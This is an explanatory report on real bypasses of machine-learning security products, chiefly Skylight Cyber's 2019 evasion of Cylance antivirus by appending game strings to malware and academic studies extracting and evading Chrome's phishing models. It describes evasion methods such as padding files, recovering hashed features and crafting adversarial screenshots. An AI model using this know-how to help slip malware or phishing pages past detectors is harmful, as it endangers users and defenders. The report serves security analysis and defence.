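# Documented real-world bypasses of commercial machine-learning security products

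## What machine-learning security products do, and what counts as a bypass

Many security products use machine learning, in which a vendor trains a statistical model on large numbers of past examples to separate the malicious from the legitimate. Antivirus programs apply such models to files, phishing filters to web pages and emails that imitate a bank or an employer, and remote identity checks to the faces of people who open an account by phone or webcam. The detector is the part of the product that decides whether a file, page, message or face is malicious or fake. Both researchers and criminals have bypassed the detectors of commercial products, and the best-known example is the 2019 bypass of Cylance's antivirus.

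### One file's path through a product

A model works on numbers, so the product must first turn the file into numbers. BlackBerry (2019), which then owned the Cylance antivirus, described the usual sequence. A parser extracts the file's features, meaning any properties that software can measure, and an algorithm analyses them. *Machine Learning for Malware Detection*, a white paper from the antivirus company Kaspersky, divides features by when the product can collect them. Before a program runs, the product can read its format, text strings and byte statistics. While the program runs, the product can also observe its behaviour.

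The algorithm combines the features into a score. Elastic, which sells software for protecting computers, describes a score between 0 and 1 and a threshold that converts it to a yes or no. The product blocks a file whose score is at or above the threshold, so with a threshold of 0.5, a file that scores 0.3 passes and one that scores 0.8 is blocked. Raising the threshold reduces false positives (legitimate inputs that the product wrongly flags) but lets more malware through.

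Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) follows one real file through this process. At 11:17 a.m. on 24 October 2017, a user in St Petersburg downloaded what looked like a Flash media player update. It was Bad Rabbit, a new piece of ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment). Windows Defender Antivirus on the user's computer flagged the file as suspicious and queried Microsoft's cloud service. Cloud models that used only metadata, a short description of the file, also rated it suspicious, but not enough to block it. The cloud service had the computer lock the file and upload it. Within seconds, a neural network analysing the file itself gave an 81.6% probability that it was malware. Microsoft had set the default blocking threshold at 90% to avoid false positives, so Defender let the ransomware run.

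Meanwhile Microsoft's service ran the sample in a sandbox, an isolated machine for watching what a program does, and recorded the changes it made. With these behavioural features added, a neural network scored the file at 90.7%, and the service began blocking it. By then Bad Rabbit had reached nine customers in four countries. The tenth downloaded it at 11:31, fourteen minutes after the first, and Defender stopped it. The service could then identify further copies by their hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents.

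This is Microsoft's own account, and it ends by praising the company's layers of protection. The embarrassing part is easier to believe because Microsoft had little motive to invent a model that recognised the ransomware and a setting that let it through. Microsoft added that a customer willing to accept more false positives could choose a lower threshold, which could have protected the first victim.

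Current products have even more layers. Microsoft's documentation for Defender Antivirus lists sixteen engines, some on the customer's computer and some in the cloud, and not all of them use machine learning. Some apply expert-written rules, scan the memory of running programs or monitor behaviour. Products across the industry still use signatures, the fingerprints of known malware that early antivirus programs relied on. Many companies also run endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which scans files and also watches how programs behave on a computer, and reports or stops attacks. Using several independent kinds of detection, so that defeating one is not enough, is called defence in depth.

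The other layers can overrule the model in either direction. A file that the model scores as harmless may still trip the behaviour engine. Defender's engine monitors more than 500 attack techniques and, according to Microsoft, can stop an attack after the file has started running. Conversely, a file with an alarming score may run because somebody has put it on an allow-list. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes Facebook's spam detection system, which is also layered. Its outer layers block bulk attacks, and only a few events reach the deep-learning model at the bottom. A spammer has to get past all the layers, so a flaw in one model may be of little use.

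### The cost of false positives

An antivirus program usually acts without user approval, so its mistakes do immediate damage. Kaspersky gives the example of removing a driver that the operating system needs, and warns that even one false positive in a million benign files can have serious consequences. Legitimate files also vastly outnumber malicious ones. If a product checks ten million clean files and a thousand malicious ones in a day, a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 produces a thousand false alarms, as many as there are malicious files, while a rate of one in a million produces ten.

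Vendors respond with high thresholds, like Microsoft's 90%, and with exceptions. Before blocking a file or raising an alert, Elastic's product checks with a cloud service whether the file is a known false positive. Customers of the security company Arctic Wolf's endpoint product can add a file to a safe list. According to Arctic Wolf's *Endpoint Defense score*, the product then treats the file as safe even if its score marks it as a threat. Kaspersky builds the caution into the model. Its software sorts files into groups by similarity, and if a file falls into a group that contained only legitimate files in training, this stage of the analysis does not scan it further. Some mixed groups contain so many popular legitimate programs that Kaspersky relies on other detection methods instead of training a model for them.

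How much an exception helps an attacker depends on how it identifies files. An exception for a specific hash covers only one file, since any change to the file produces a new hash. If the exception is based on similarity instead, it covers any file with the right features, including malicious ones. A vendor who wants fewer complaints about blocked software has good reason to prefer similarity, because the exception will also cover the software's next version.

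### Where the model runs and what an attacker can see

Vendors often ship the trained model to customers as part of the product. This on-device model returns a result within milliseconds and needs no connection, but an attacker can also obtain the product and study the model in private for as long as necessary. A server-side model stays on the vendor's machines, where outsiders see at most its outputs and the vendor can replace it quickly. Many products combine the two. Microsoft explains that Defender customers who turn off cloud protection have only the local models and similar functions left.

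The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) sorts attackers on machine-learning systems by how much they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, they know little or nothing and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between. An on-device model does not automatically give white-box access, since somebody first has to find the model inside the product and work out how it reads a file.

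What an attacker learns from each query also depends on what the product returns. An attacker who sees only "blocked", rather than a score, learns almost nothing about whether a change helped until the verdict flips. NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, but that figure assumes a model that answers every query, and some security products answer none. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes that outsiders can neither query a network intrusion detector nor see its gradients, the derivatives that show which change to the input would move the score most. Apruzzese and colleagues call such systems "invisible" to their users and therefore to real attackers.

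A transfer attack doesn't require access to the target model's internals. The attacker trains a substitute model, uses full knowledge of it to build an input that fools it, and then tries the same input on the real target. This often works because, according to NIST's summary of the research, different models trained for the same task tend to have overlapping boundaries between classes.

### Four things that go by the name of bypass

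Journalists use "bypass" for at least four different events. One is evasion, in which the attacker changes a malicious input so that its score falls on the legitimate side of the model's threshold while the input still does its job. This is harder with malware than with pictures, because a program may not start after its bytes are altered, while a photograph is still a photograph after small changes to its pixels. NIST notes that methods from image research often produce infeasible results when applied unchanged to security data. The most serious form of evasion is a universal bypass, a single fixed change that gets most malicious inputs past the model without being adapted to each one.

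Model extraction means recovering a model, or a working copy of it, from a product or its answers. NIST classes extraction as an attack on privacy, and by itself it lets nothing malicious through. But a good copy turns a black-box problem into something close to a white-box one. The attacker can search the copy for weaknesses without sending the vendor any suspicious queries, then use the results against the product.

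Many of the bypasses reported in the trade press have little to do with the model. Attackers may switch off the sensor, the component that collects data for the detector, or work in a part of the computer that it does not monitor. The model then makes no error, because it receives no data about the attack. Paganini uses "bypass" in this sense in *New Bring Your Own Installer (BYOI) technique allows to bypass EDR*, which describes a technique against the endpoint software itself.

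Malware may also get through because it is new. Bad Rabbit got past Defender nine times, and Microsoft's account doesn't suggest that its makers designed it to deceive a model. Kaspersky considers this normal because malware authors keep releasing versions that differ from the training examples, software companies keep releasing new legitimate programs, and the share of malware that a model detects falls in the months after training. The usual remedy is regular retraining.

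The line between new malware and evasion is not always clear. A malware author who tests each version against an antivirus program and releases the one that passes is practising a crude form of black-box evasion, but an analyst who has only the released file usually cannot tell that this happened. The following sections cover cases in which somebody fooled or copied a model. They include sensor tampering and new malware for comparison, since an attacker can use these instead. Apruzzese and colleagues expect a real attacker to choose the cheapest strategy, which may not involve the model.

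### Kinds of evidence

The evidence for these cases comes from very different places, and a finding that is solid for one purpose may be useless for another.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineering report (researchers take a product apart) | How one version of a detector works and why it fails | Whether any criminal has used the flaw |
| Laboratory test (researchers try altered inputs on products) | How often an alteration succeeds under stated conditions | How the complete product performs on a customer's computer |
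| Vendor self-test, or red-teaming (a company attacks its own detector) | Weaknesses that an outsider might need years to find | What the company found and did not publish |
| Field observation (records of attacks in the wild, meaning by real attackers on real targets) | What attackers actually do | Attacks that nobody noticed |
| Police or court record | Who did it, for how much money, and often by what means | How common the method is among people who were never caught |
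| Survey | What practitioners have met and what worries them | The true number of attacks |
| Incident register (a public catalogue of cases) | The range of cases that somebody has reported | How often such attacks happen |

Laboratory results from VirusTotal, a website that scans uploaded files with many antivirus engines, need particular care. VirusTotal's *Why don't you have statistics comparing antivirus performance?* advises against using the service to compare products. Its engines are command-line versions, which may lack the desktop product's behaviour analysis, and vendors sometimes set them to a different level of aggressiveness. VirusTotal adds elsewhere that vendors very often configure their engines specially for the site, for instance with stronger heuristics or unfinished signatures. A file that passes every engine on the site might therefore still be caught on a customer's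 computer, where behaviour analysis is active, and a file that an engine catches on the site might get past the commercial product.

Registers have a different problem because they mix demonstrations with crimes. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms from AI, includes the researchers' work on Cylance. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world cases, most of them from ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. It separated out cases in which academics had attacked a production system without malice, because it was unclear who would mount such an attack in earnest. NIST similarly lists fraud against face checks among real attacks, but says that researchers demonstrated the malware and email cases in ATLAS and that no attacks in the wild resulted. A register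 cannot establish that no attacks resulted, because it contains only what somebody noticed and chose to report.

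## The 2019 bypass of Cylance's antivirus

On 18 July 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the Sydney security company Skylight Cyber published a way to make Cylance's antivirus rate known malware as harmless. They added a fixed block of text from a video game to the end of each malicious file. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how they reverse-engineered the product to find this method.

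Companies installed Cylance's antivirus, CylancePROTECT, on their employees' computers. BlackBerry bought Cylance in 2019 for $1.4 billion. Cylance's selling point was that a well-trained model recognises malware nobody has seen before, so customers no longer need a constant supply of new signatures. It had commissioned a test from SE Labs, a company that assesses security products. According to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019), a 2015 version of the software detected variants of the Cerber ransomware and other malicious programs that appeared only in 2016 and 2018. This was a good result against new malware, but Ashkenazy and Zini set out to fool this particular model, which the makers of those programs had probably not tried to do.

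In SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, Ashkenazy said he wanted to target a well-known vendor that relied almost entirely on machine learning, which ruled out Symantec and Trend Micro. He tried to get CrowdStrike's product but found it harder to obtain than Cylance's, which was easy to download. The analysis, bypass and write-up took about a week. Neither man claimed to be an expert in machine learning.

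### From a log entry to a private copy of the scorer

The researchers turned on detailed logging in Cylance's software, which let them read the scores that the detector gave to files. Scores ran from -1000 for the most malicious files to 1000 for the most harmless, so a higher score meant a safer file, the reverse of the 0-to-1 scale described in the previous section.

The first test file was Mimikatz, a well-known tool for stealing passwords from Windows computers. Ashkenazy and Zini had changed a single byte, which was enough to defeat any signature based on the file's hash. Cylance scored the altered copy at -852 and detected it. The researchers gave the product credit for this because they thought more than half of its competitors would have missed the file.

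They then worked out where the score came from. Cylance had obfuscated its code to make it hard to read, but the researchers could still follow its structure. Patent documents and public talks about the product also helped. The model was in an encrypted file inside the product. The product also had to contain the key, because the software on the customer's computer must decrypt the model to use it. This kind of encryption slows an attacker down but cannot keep a determined one out.

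The researchers expected to spend days or weeks studying the decrypted model, but before they began, they found that other programs could call Cylance's scoring component directly. They wrote a small program that passed a file to the component and received a score. The component scored the altered Mimikatz at -0.852764 on a scale of -1 to 1, the same figure as in the log.

With a private copy of the scorer, the researchers could now change a file, measure the change in its score to six decimal places, and repeat this as often as they liked.

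### Seven thousand features and one score

With the scorer running under their control, Ashkenazy and Zini traced how it processed a file. The parser measured properties of the program, such as the number and names of its sections, whether its checksum was correct, and how many of the system functions it requested are useful for inserting code into other programs. The engine then compared each property with known values. It checked the date stamp in the file's header against 3,523 date ranges, each with instructions to raise or lower certain features. Separate instructions applied to dates outside every range. Thousands of lines of similar code converted the file into a list of 7,000 numbers.

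Ryan Permeh, Cylance's founder and chief scientist, told Vice that the engine looked at 4 million features and had been trained on about a billion files. Both this count and the figure of 7,000 features may be right. Skylight Cyber supposed that Cylance had started with a far larger set and kept the 7,000 most informative, a common step in building such models.

Three matrices (tables of numbers) turned the list into a score. If x stands for the 7,000 features after some rescaling, the calculation was:

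s = f₃(C · f₂(B · f₁(A · x)))

Matrix A reduces the 7,000 features to 256 intermediate values, B turns those into another 256, and C combines these into the single score s. Each f is a function such as tanh, which squeezes any number into a fixed range. Skylight Cyber thought the matrices were a fast approximation of a larger neural network, but they may equally have been the network itself, since an ordinary neural network consists of such multiplications with squeezing functions between them. The matrices hold about 1.9 million numbers, a small model even by 2019 standards.

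This arithmetic shows how a file with many signs of malice can still get a good score. Each of the first 256 values starts as a weighted sum of all 7,000 features, so changing some features shifts the sum by the same amount whatever the others show. If an attacker can shift the sum far enough, the remaining features barely affect the result, because the squeezing function flattens large numbers, so that tanh of 5 and tanh of 8 are both almost exactly 1. No single feature could guarantee a malicious verdict. A person who finds password-stealing code in a program will still consider it malicious after finding video game menus next to it, but in a weighted sum the menus can outweigh the code.

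### The centroids

A second mechanism could overrule the score. Luan, Wolff and Wallace (2019) describe it in a Cylance patent, *Centroid for improving machine learning classification and info retrieval*. The model treats each file as a point in a space with one dimension per feature and draws a boundary between malicious and clean files, but some files end up on the wrong side. To correct these errors, Cylance marks off a region around a cluster of misplaced files and reverses the verdict for every file inside it. It calls this region a centroid.

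In the simplest version, a centroid is a centre c and a radius r. A file with features z belongs to it if the ordinary straight-line distance between the two points is no greater than the radius:

√((z₁ − c₁)² + (z₂ − c₂)² + …) ≤ r

In their patent, Luan and colleagues give an example with five malicious files that the model had misclassified as clean, each described by seven features. The average of the five, called the centroid, is (0.2, 1, 0.6, 1, 2.8, 1, 0.8). The farthest file is about 2.6 from the centroid, so a radius of 2.6 covers all five. A new file at a distance of 2 would then count as malicious even if the model had classified it as clean, while a file at a distance of 3 would keep the model's classification. If a region becomes too wide, the system shrinks it and covers the files left outside with several smaller regions. Luan and colleagues also warn that updating the model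 can move files to new positions, so the company may have to recalculate the centroids.

The same method also works for legitimate programs that the model wrongly blocks. BlackBerry's *Use of centroids in the Cylance Engine* explains that centroids adjust the classification of a group of files between engine updates. Permeh told Vice that Cylance retrained its models only about every six months, which is too long to wait for a customer whose legitimate software has stopped working. Skylight Cyber had suspected from the code alone that the main model had made mistakes and the developers needed a quick fix. Centroids were already in use before July 2019, since release notes from Dell, which sold Cylance's software as Dell Threat Defense, mention a fault with centroid versions in November 2018.

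Ashkenazy and Zini found a few dozen centroids in the product. Files close enough to a centroid were exempted, so an obvious attack was to change a piece of malware until it was close enough too. They quickly gave up this idea because the distance depended on thousands of features, some of which are extremely hard to alter in a working program.

The centroids' names were also useful to the researchers, because one was the name of a well-known online game. The researchers reasoned that Cylance must have had enough trouble with the game to make an exception for it. If the company had later retrained the main model to classify the game correctly, the model might have learned to treat anything typical of the game's files as a strong sign that a file was harmless.

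### Text at the end of a file

The game's strings, the readable pieces of text in a program such as menu entries and error messages, were distinctive and easy to copy. Cylance's engine looked up every string it found in a file in a large table, and each match changed some of the 7,000 features. The table held only hashes of the strings, so the researchers knew that certain strings mattered but couldn't read them. The game's strings were likely candidates, so the researchers bought the game, extracted about 5 megabytes of text from its main program and added all of it to the end of the Mimikatz copy that had scored -852. The new score was 0.9998944, or 999 on the log's scale.

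Mimikatz still worked because the extra data was added after the file's last section. A Windows program file begins with headers that list its sections and give the point where execution starts. When somebody opens the program, Windows loads the listed sections into memory and starts at that point, so it does not load data added after them. Cylance's parser, however, collected strings from the whole file, so its string features depended on bytes that had no effect on the program's behaviour.

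Most other features were harder for an attacker to manipulate. Reducing the number of sections in a program, for example, takes work specific to that program, whereas a criminal who has bought or stolen a piece of malware can add text to the end of it without understanding the code. Cylance could not have treated every file with extra data at the end as suspicious, because legitimate installers often store the files they unpack there, and digital signatures are usually there too.

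The researchers later kept only the strings that appeared in the model's table, which cut the addition from 5 megabytes to 60 kilobytes, and the bypass still worked. They could compare the strings with the table only because it had shipped with the product.

Several news reports ran the two mechanisms together. SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution* put the model's bias down to programmers who had whitelisted the game. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, supposed that Cylance had trained the product to ignore the game altogether. In the researchers' own account, the centroid told them which game to buy, and the strings then did their work through the main model. The results fit this better. An exempted program would get the same verdict every time, whereas the scores of the altered malware varied widely. In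 the figures given to Vice, the WannaCry ransomware went from -1000 to 545 and Mimikatz from -799 to 998. (The Mimikatz figures differ slightly from the published ones, perhaps because the researchers scored another copy.)

The inference from the centroid to a biased model is plausible but unconfirmed, because Cylance never published how it trained the model. In September 2019 Skylight Cyber added that text from many other games worked just as well, which suggests that the model favoured games in general rather than that a single exception caused the bias. Games often contain copy protection and anti-cheating code that conceals how they work, as malware does, so they could easily cause false positives. Permeh partly conceded the point about training, telling Vice that a model learns the attributes of good files and that "it's entirely possible that we overestimated the goodness of that".

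### The tests and their success rates

Ashkenazy and Zini first tried the added text on the ten most common malware families of May 2019, as listed by the Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit. In their summary they report success with all ten, but in the body of the article they write that almost all of the samples went from extremely malicious to harmless. They then repeated the test on 384 malicious files downloaded from online collections.

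The reported rate for these files varied by source. Vice and SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* printed slightly different figures, and both differed more clearly from the one in the researchers' article. Two weeks after the disclosure, the CERT Coordination Center, a US body that publishes warnings about software flaws, gave two more figures in its notice *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), one of which came from Cylance.

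| Figure given by | Success rate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| SecurityWeek | Over 83% | The 384 files |
| Vice | About 84% | The 384 files, text added |
| CERT Coordination Center | About 85% | Malicious files tested, as reported to it |
| Skylight Cyber | 88.54% | The 384 files, text added several times |
| Cylance, quoted by the CERT Coordination Center | 50% | Cylance's internal tests |

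The first three figures almost certainly describe one result. "Over 83%" and "about 84%" both fit 321 or 322 of the 384 files, and 85% looks like the same number rounded to the nearest five. The 88.54% figure comes from a later, stronger version of the attack, in which 340 files passed. The researchers noticed that adding the block of text more than once raised the scores further, probably because each additional match affected the same features again. SC Media and others rounded 88.54% to "almost 90 percent".

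These rates include any files that Cylance would have missed without the added text, but there cannot have been many. According to Vice, the 384 files had an average score of -0.92 before the change, on a scale whose minimum is -1. An average that low means at most about 8% of the files scored above zero, so Cylance missed at most about 30 to begin with, and probably far fewer. After the change, the average was 0.63.

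Cylance's 50% figure is harder to evaluate because the CERT Coordination Center, which calls it a "bypass creation success rate", does not mention which files Cylance used, how many, or whether the testers added the text once or several times. Cylance may have chosen a more varied set of malware than Skylight Cyber found online. It also had an interest in a low number, and Skylight Cyber in a high one. Only Skylight Cyber described its sample and method, so its figure deserves more weight, though nobody has published a replication.

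The difference between a 50% and an 88% success rate matters less for customers' safety than it seems. An attacker with a copy of the product can score each altered file before sending it out and use one that passes, so a 50% rate means about two attempts for each success. The CERT Coordination Center reached the same conclusion and judged the effort low at either rate.

### The dispute over "universal"

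On the day of the disclosure, BlackBerry (2019) confirmed that the flaw could bypass "the anti-malware component of the product". But three days later, it wrote that the technique was not a universal bypass and affected only one of several anti-malware components "in certain circumstances". It did not explain what those circumstances were. BlackBerry also listed the protections that remained, which included memory defence, script control and control over connected devices in CylancePROTECT itself, as well as two separate offerings, the EDR product CylanceOPTICS and a monitoring service.

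The argument over the word "universal" is mostly about definitions. Skylight Cyber used it in its usual sense. In the researchers' experience, getting a particular program past an antivirus had always been possible, but it took time and skill for every new program, and here the same block of text was used for all of them. By that standard, a change that let 84% of files through counts as universal, though the word would be a stretch at Cylance's figure of 50%. The bypass was not universal in the sense of working on every file, since 44 of the 384 failed to get through even with repeated text.

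Ashkenazy and Zini also tested whether other parts of Cylance's product would stop the malware. They ran modified malware on virtual machines (simulated computers) with the product active, and nothing blocked it. Vice also reported this test, adding that the researchers had thought the product might still catch the files by their actions. The result contradicts any suggestion that the remaining layers would normally have made up for the model's mistake.

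The test still leaves some room for BlackBerry's objection. Skylight Cyber mentions running the files just after it discusses its first trials, on a number of known malicious programs and hacking tools, and before it describes the 384 files. It does not say how many files it ran in total or which product settings it used. Integris, an IT services company, reported that Cylance advised customers to set memory protection and script control to blocking mode, so some customers presumably ran the product without those settings. Memory protection in blocking mode might have stopped some of the test files. Script control would not have helped, because the files were ordinary programs. Nobody tested the separate EDR product.

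However, Permeh, who designed the machine-learning engine, told Vice that the product did include signatures and fixed rules but that the machine learning took precedence in detection. If so, the model was the decisive component in practice, because its mistaken verdict could override a correct one from another component. Dell's release notes for August 2019 also list a fix for a fault that allowed "bypass of the local scoring engine", without limiting the fault to particular circumstances. The researchers had not defeated everything BlackBerry sold, as the company said, but a customer who relied on CylancePROTECT alone, configured like the researchers' machines, had little protection against the altered files until BlackBerry's patch arrived. BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) later reported that the updated product had stopped every altered file in a retest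 by SE Labs, and repeated that the bypass had not been universal.

### One product in July 2019

Ashkenazy and Zini chose the product most likely to fail in this way. It relied on its model more than its competitors did, and they could download it. Their result shows that such a bypass can exist in a widely sold antivirus, but not how likely one is in other products. Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that the effect of a bypass like this depends on how much weight the product gives its model. He thought Symantec and Trend Micro were not at risk for that reason, and suspected that Deep Instinct's and Endgame's products might be vulnerable to the same process, though probably not to the same trick. He had not tested any of these four companies' products.

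Martijn Grooten, then editor of the testing organisation Virus Bulletin, was not surprised. He told Vice that malware that looks like benign files will pass because "this is how AI works". The CERT Coordination Center considered Cylance's exemption mechanism an uncommon design, but it considered the product's heavy reliance on particular details a common weakness of machine learning. It expected the researchers' method of recovering features to work on other security products that use machine learning, and it doubted that removing the worst features would stop attackers from finding others to exploit. Its reasoning came largely from research on other kinds of input, such as faces and road scenes, and it acknowledged knowing of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes deception harder.

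The date also matters, because the strings worked against one version of the model and retraining could stop them from working. Permeh expected retraining to be quick once he knew the details. Ashkenazy did not, because the model's bias towards games helped prevent false positives. He told Vice that Cylance had been getting false positives on games, so removing the bias might make the model block them again.

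## Copying and evading the phishing filters inside web browsers

Google's Chrome browser had over a billion users by 2015. Its phishing filter, like Cylance's antivirus, relied on a model that ran on the user's device, so anyone could study it. In three academic studies of the filter, published in 2016, 2020 and 2023, every altered phishing page got past the part under test.

Unlike Ashkenazy and Zini, the researchers could read the source code of the program around the model, because Google builds Chrome from the open-source browser Chromium. Google had disguised the model itself.

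### How Chrome scored a page

Liang, Su and colleagues, of Renmin University of China, published the first study, *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*, in 2016. They found that Chrome first compared a page's address with lists of known malware and phishing sites. Such lists lag because phishers keep setting up new sites, so Chrome then ran its model on every page not on a list. The model's features came from the page's address, its structure (for example, whether it had a password field) and the words in its text.

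The model was a logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted pieces of evidence and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. It had 2,130 rules, each with a weight. The first rule added the same amount to every page. Each of the others depended on one to four features, whose values ran from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). A rule contributed its weight multiplied by the values of all its features, so a rule with two yes-or-no features counted only if the page had both. If L stands for the sum of all the contributions, known as the log-odds, then:

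score = e^L / (1 + e^L)

At L = 0 the score is 0.5, which was Chrome's threshold, so the filter flagged a page whenever the evidence for phishing outweighed the evidence against it.

One rule that Liang and colleagues recovered had a weight of about -1.27 and two features, both signs of a legitimate page. Suppose a phishing page has neither feature and a log-odds of 1.2. Its score is 0.77, and Chrome flags it. If the phisher adds both features and nothing else changes, the log-odds fall to -0.07 and the score to 0.48, so the page passes and can still steal passwords.

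When the model flagged a page, Chrome sent the page's address to the servers of Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous sites, which could analyse the page more fully with a larger model. Chrome blocked the page only if the servers confirmed that it was phishing. This spared Google from examining every page that a billion people opened, but a page that scored below the threshold did not trigger the fuller check. An attacker therefore had to beat only the small model on the user's computer, which was also the only one open to inspection. Google could still discover the page in some other way and add it to its lists, but this visitor would already have seen it.

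### Guessing the hashed features

Liang and colleagues could read the rules' weights from the memory of a running browser. The features were harder to recover because Google had stored them as hashes, as Cylance did with its table of strings. An attacker cannot read the original text from a hash, but can hash a guess and check whether the result appears in the model. This works whenever the hidden text is predictable, as the domain names and phrases typical of phishing pages are.

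The model had 1,009 distinct features. The researchers worked out 14 from the browser's code and attacked the other 995 by hashing large collections of web addresses, text in seven languages and short combinations of letters. After about a day of computing, they had recovered 801 of these. This gave them every feature of 1,807 of the 2,130 rules and at least one feature of another 196, while the remaining 127 stayed completely hidden. Of the 100 rules that counted most strongly in a page's favour, they recovered 77 in full and 21 in part.

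To test this knowledge, they took 100 recent phishing pages from PhishTank, a public register of phishing sites, and altered each in two ways, by adding features that lowered the score and, separately, by removing features that raised it. A page imitating Chase Bank began with a score of 0.9986. Adding six phrases lowered it to 0.2784, and in a separate trial, removing four phrases lowered it to 0.4591. In log-odds, the six added phrases moved the page from about 6.6 to about -1, outweighing all the evidence that had made the model almost certain the page was phishing. With either method, all 100 pages got past the filter in the then-current version of Chrome.

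When the researchers added only structural features, each page needed 2.2 on average and never more than six. The strongest rules were the same for every page, so one fixed set of additions would presumably have got most pages past the filter.

According to Liang and colleagues, Google's developers had considered attacks of this kind on their server-side model and thought them limited or expensive, because a phisher who made a page look legitimate to the model would also make it less useful or less like the site it imitated. But the model on the user's computer also counted text hidden from visitors. As with the text added to malware in the Cylance case, an attacker could change the model's input without changing what the victim saw or ran.

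### The same filter with less knowledge

In *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers*, Lei, Chen and colleagues (2020) criticized the 2016 study for assuming that the attacker knew almost everything about the model, which better disguise of the code might prevent, and for altering pages in ways that could visibly damage them. Their own attack had stricter conditions: every page had to keep its functions and appearance. A pixel-by-pixel comparison of screenshots from before and after the changes found no difference.

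They examined a much later version of Chromium and again counted 2,130 rules and 995 hashed features, so Google had apparently not replaced the rule set since the first study. By hashing text and addresses from real websites, they recovered 878 of the 995 features in about 12 hours, half the time the first team had needed.

Lei and colleagues first ran 3,000 unaltered phishing sites through the filter, and it flagged 305. About nine in ten therefore got past this model without any changes, although Google's lists might have caught some of them. The low detection rate is partly a result of keeping false positives low. They cite an earlier comparison of 14 tools in which Chrome's filter had the lowest false-positive rate. Their 100% success rate covers only the 305 pages that the filter flagged. The 2016 study's success rate presumably also covers only pages that the filter had caught, since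 every page in it needed at least one change.

They then attacked those 305 pages with three levels of knowledge of the filter. In the white-box attack they used both the rules and the weights. In the grey-box attack they used only the rules, because Google could change the weights often. In the black-box attack they used neither, and instead altered parts of the page and kept the changes that lowered the score. They also tested some of the altered pages on TrafficLight, Bitdefender's browser extension for detecting phishing pages.

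| What the attack used | Altered pages that passed Chrome's filter | Altered pages that passed TrafficLight |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and weights (white-box) | 305 of 305 | 0 of 32 |
| Rules only (grey-box) | 305 of 305 | 16 of 32 |
| Only the score after each change (black-box) | 305 of 305 | 26 of 32 |

The black-box result is weaker than its name suggests, because the attack needed the page's exact score at every step. Lei and colleagues had modified Chromium to print these scores, but an ordinary visitor sees only whether Chrome blocks the page. They left attacks that use only this verdict for future work. Their black-box attacker knew nothing about the rules but had unlimited private access to the scorer, as Skylight Cyber had to Cylance's. Such access is realistic for an on-device model but usually not for one on a server.

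Changing existing parts of the page was enough to evade the filter in 298 of the 305 black-box cases. The other seven also needed new invisible elements, at least 543 each. The highest number needed was 1,032, which took the computer about 0.3 seconds.

### Transfer to TrafficLight

The TrafficLight test was a transfer attack. Lei and colleagues had no information about how the product worked, and Bitdefender did part of the processing in the cloud. TrafficLight detected only 32 of the 305 original pages, so the researchers tested the three altered versions of each of those 32.

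The pages made with the most knowledge of Chrome's filter did worst against TrafficLight, which detected all 32. The white-box attack looked for the smallest change that would work, often to a single feature with a large weight in Chrome's rules. That feature may have had little or no weight in TrafficLight. The black-box attack, without that knowledge, altered much more of each page, and for 26 pages some of these changes also affected TrafficLight's verdict. An attacker who cannot inspect the target therefore does better by making broad changes than precise ones.

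The usual figure for this result, 81.25%, is imprecise because it comes from only 32 pages. If they were a random sample, 26 successes would be consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 65% to 91%. They were not a random sample, because the researchers included only pages that both Chrome's filter and TrafficLight detected. The researchers could not determine why pages that evaded Chrome's filter also evaded TrafficLight, but suggested that TrafficLight may use similar features. They tried other anti-phishing tools too but could not collect the verdicts automatically, so the result covers one product.

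### Chrome's image model

Google later gave Chrome a second model, which classified a picture of the page instead of its code. Miao, Feng and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on the 2016 study, tested it in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (2023).

Classifying a screenshot of the page partly defends against the earlier attacks, because hidden text does not appear in the image. Chrome took a screenshot, shrank it to 48 by 48 pixels, enlarged it to 224 by 224 and passed it to a neural network with 55 hidden layers. The network returned one score for harmless pages and 18 for kinds of phishing, and each phishing score had its own threshold. Google had hashed the labels, but the researchers inferred from the model's output that the 18 kinds probably corresponded to frequently imitated companies such as Microsoft and Netflix.

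Miao and colleagues copied the model, a file of about 3 megabytes, from the browser's memory. The copy could classify pictures but was of little direct use for an attack, because Google had shipped a compressed version that could not calculate gradients. The researchers therefore rebuilt it in a form that could. Both the rebuilt model and the original classified all 20 test pages correctly. This was full model extraction, which Ashkenazy and Zini had not needed.

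The filter's weak point was the step that shrinks the screen image to a small picture. A 1,920-by-1,080 screen has about two million pixels and the small picture has 2,304, so each pixel in the small picture represents about 900 on the screen. An attacker can therefore change one pixel in the small picture by altering hundreds of screen pixels, each too slightly to attract attention. Miao and colleagues used the gradients to find pixels that influenced the model's output but that people were unlikely to look at. They then calculated a full-size picture that would shrink to the altered version, and built a working page that displayed it. This took an average of 10.7 minutes per page on a computer without a graphics card.

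The researchers tested 135 real phishing pages that the image model had recognised, and after the changes all of them evaded it. They hosted the pages on their own server to keep them from spreading. Chrome doesn't classify pages at local addresses, so they switched off that exemption in a copy of Chromium. The exemption doesn't affect how the model scores a picture, so the result probably holds for the ordinary browser.

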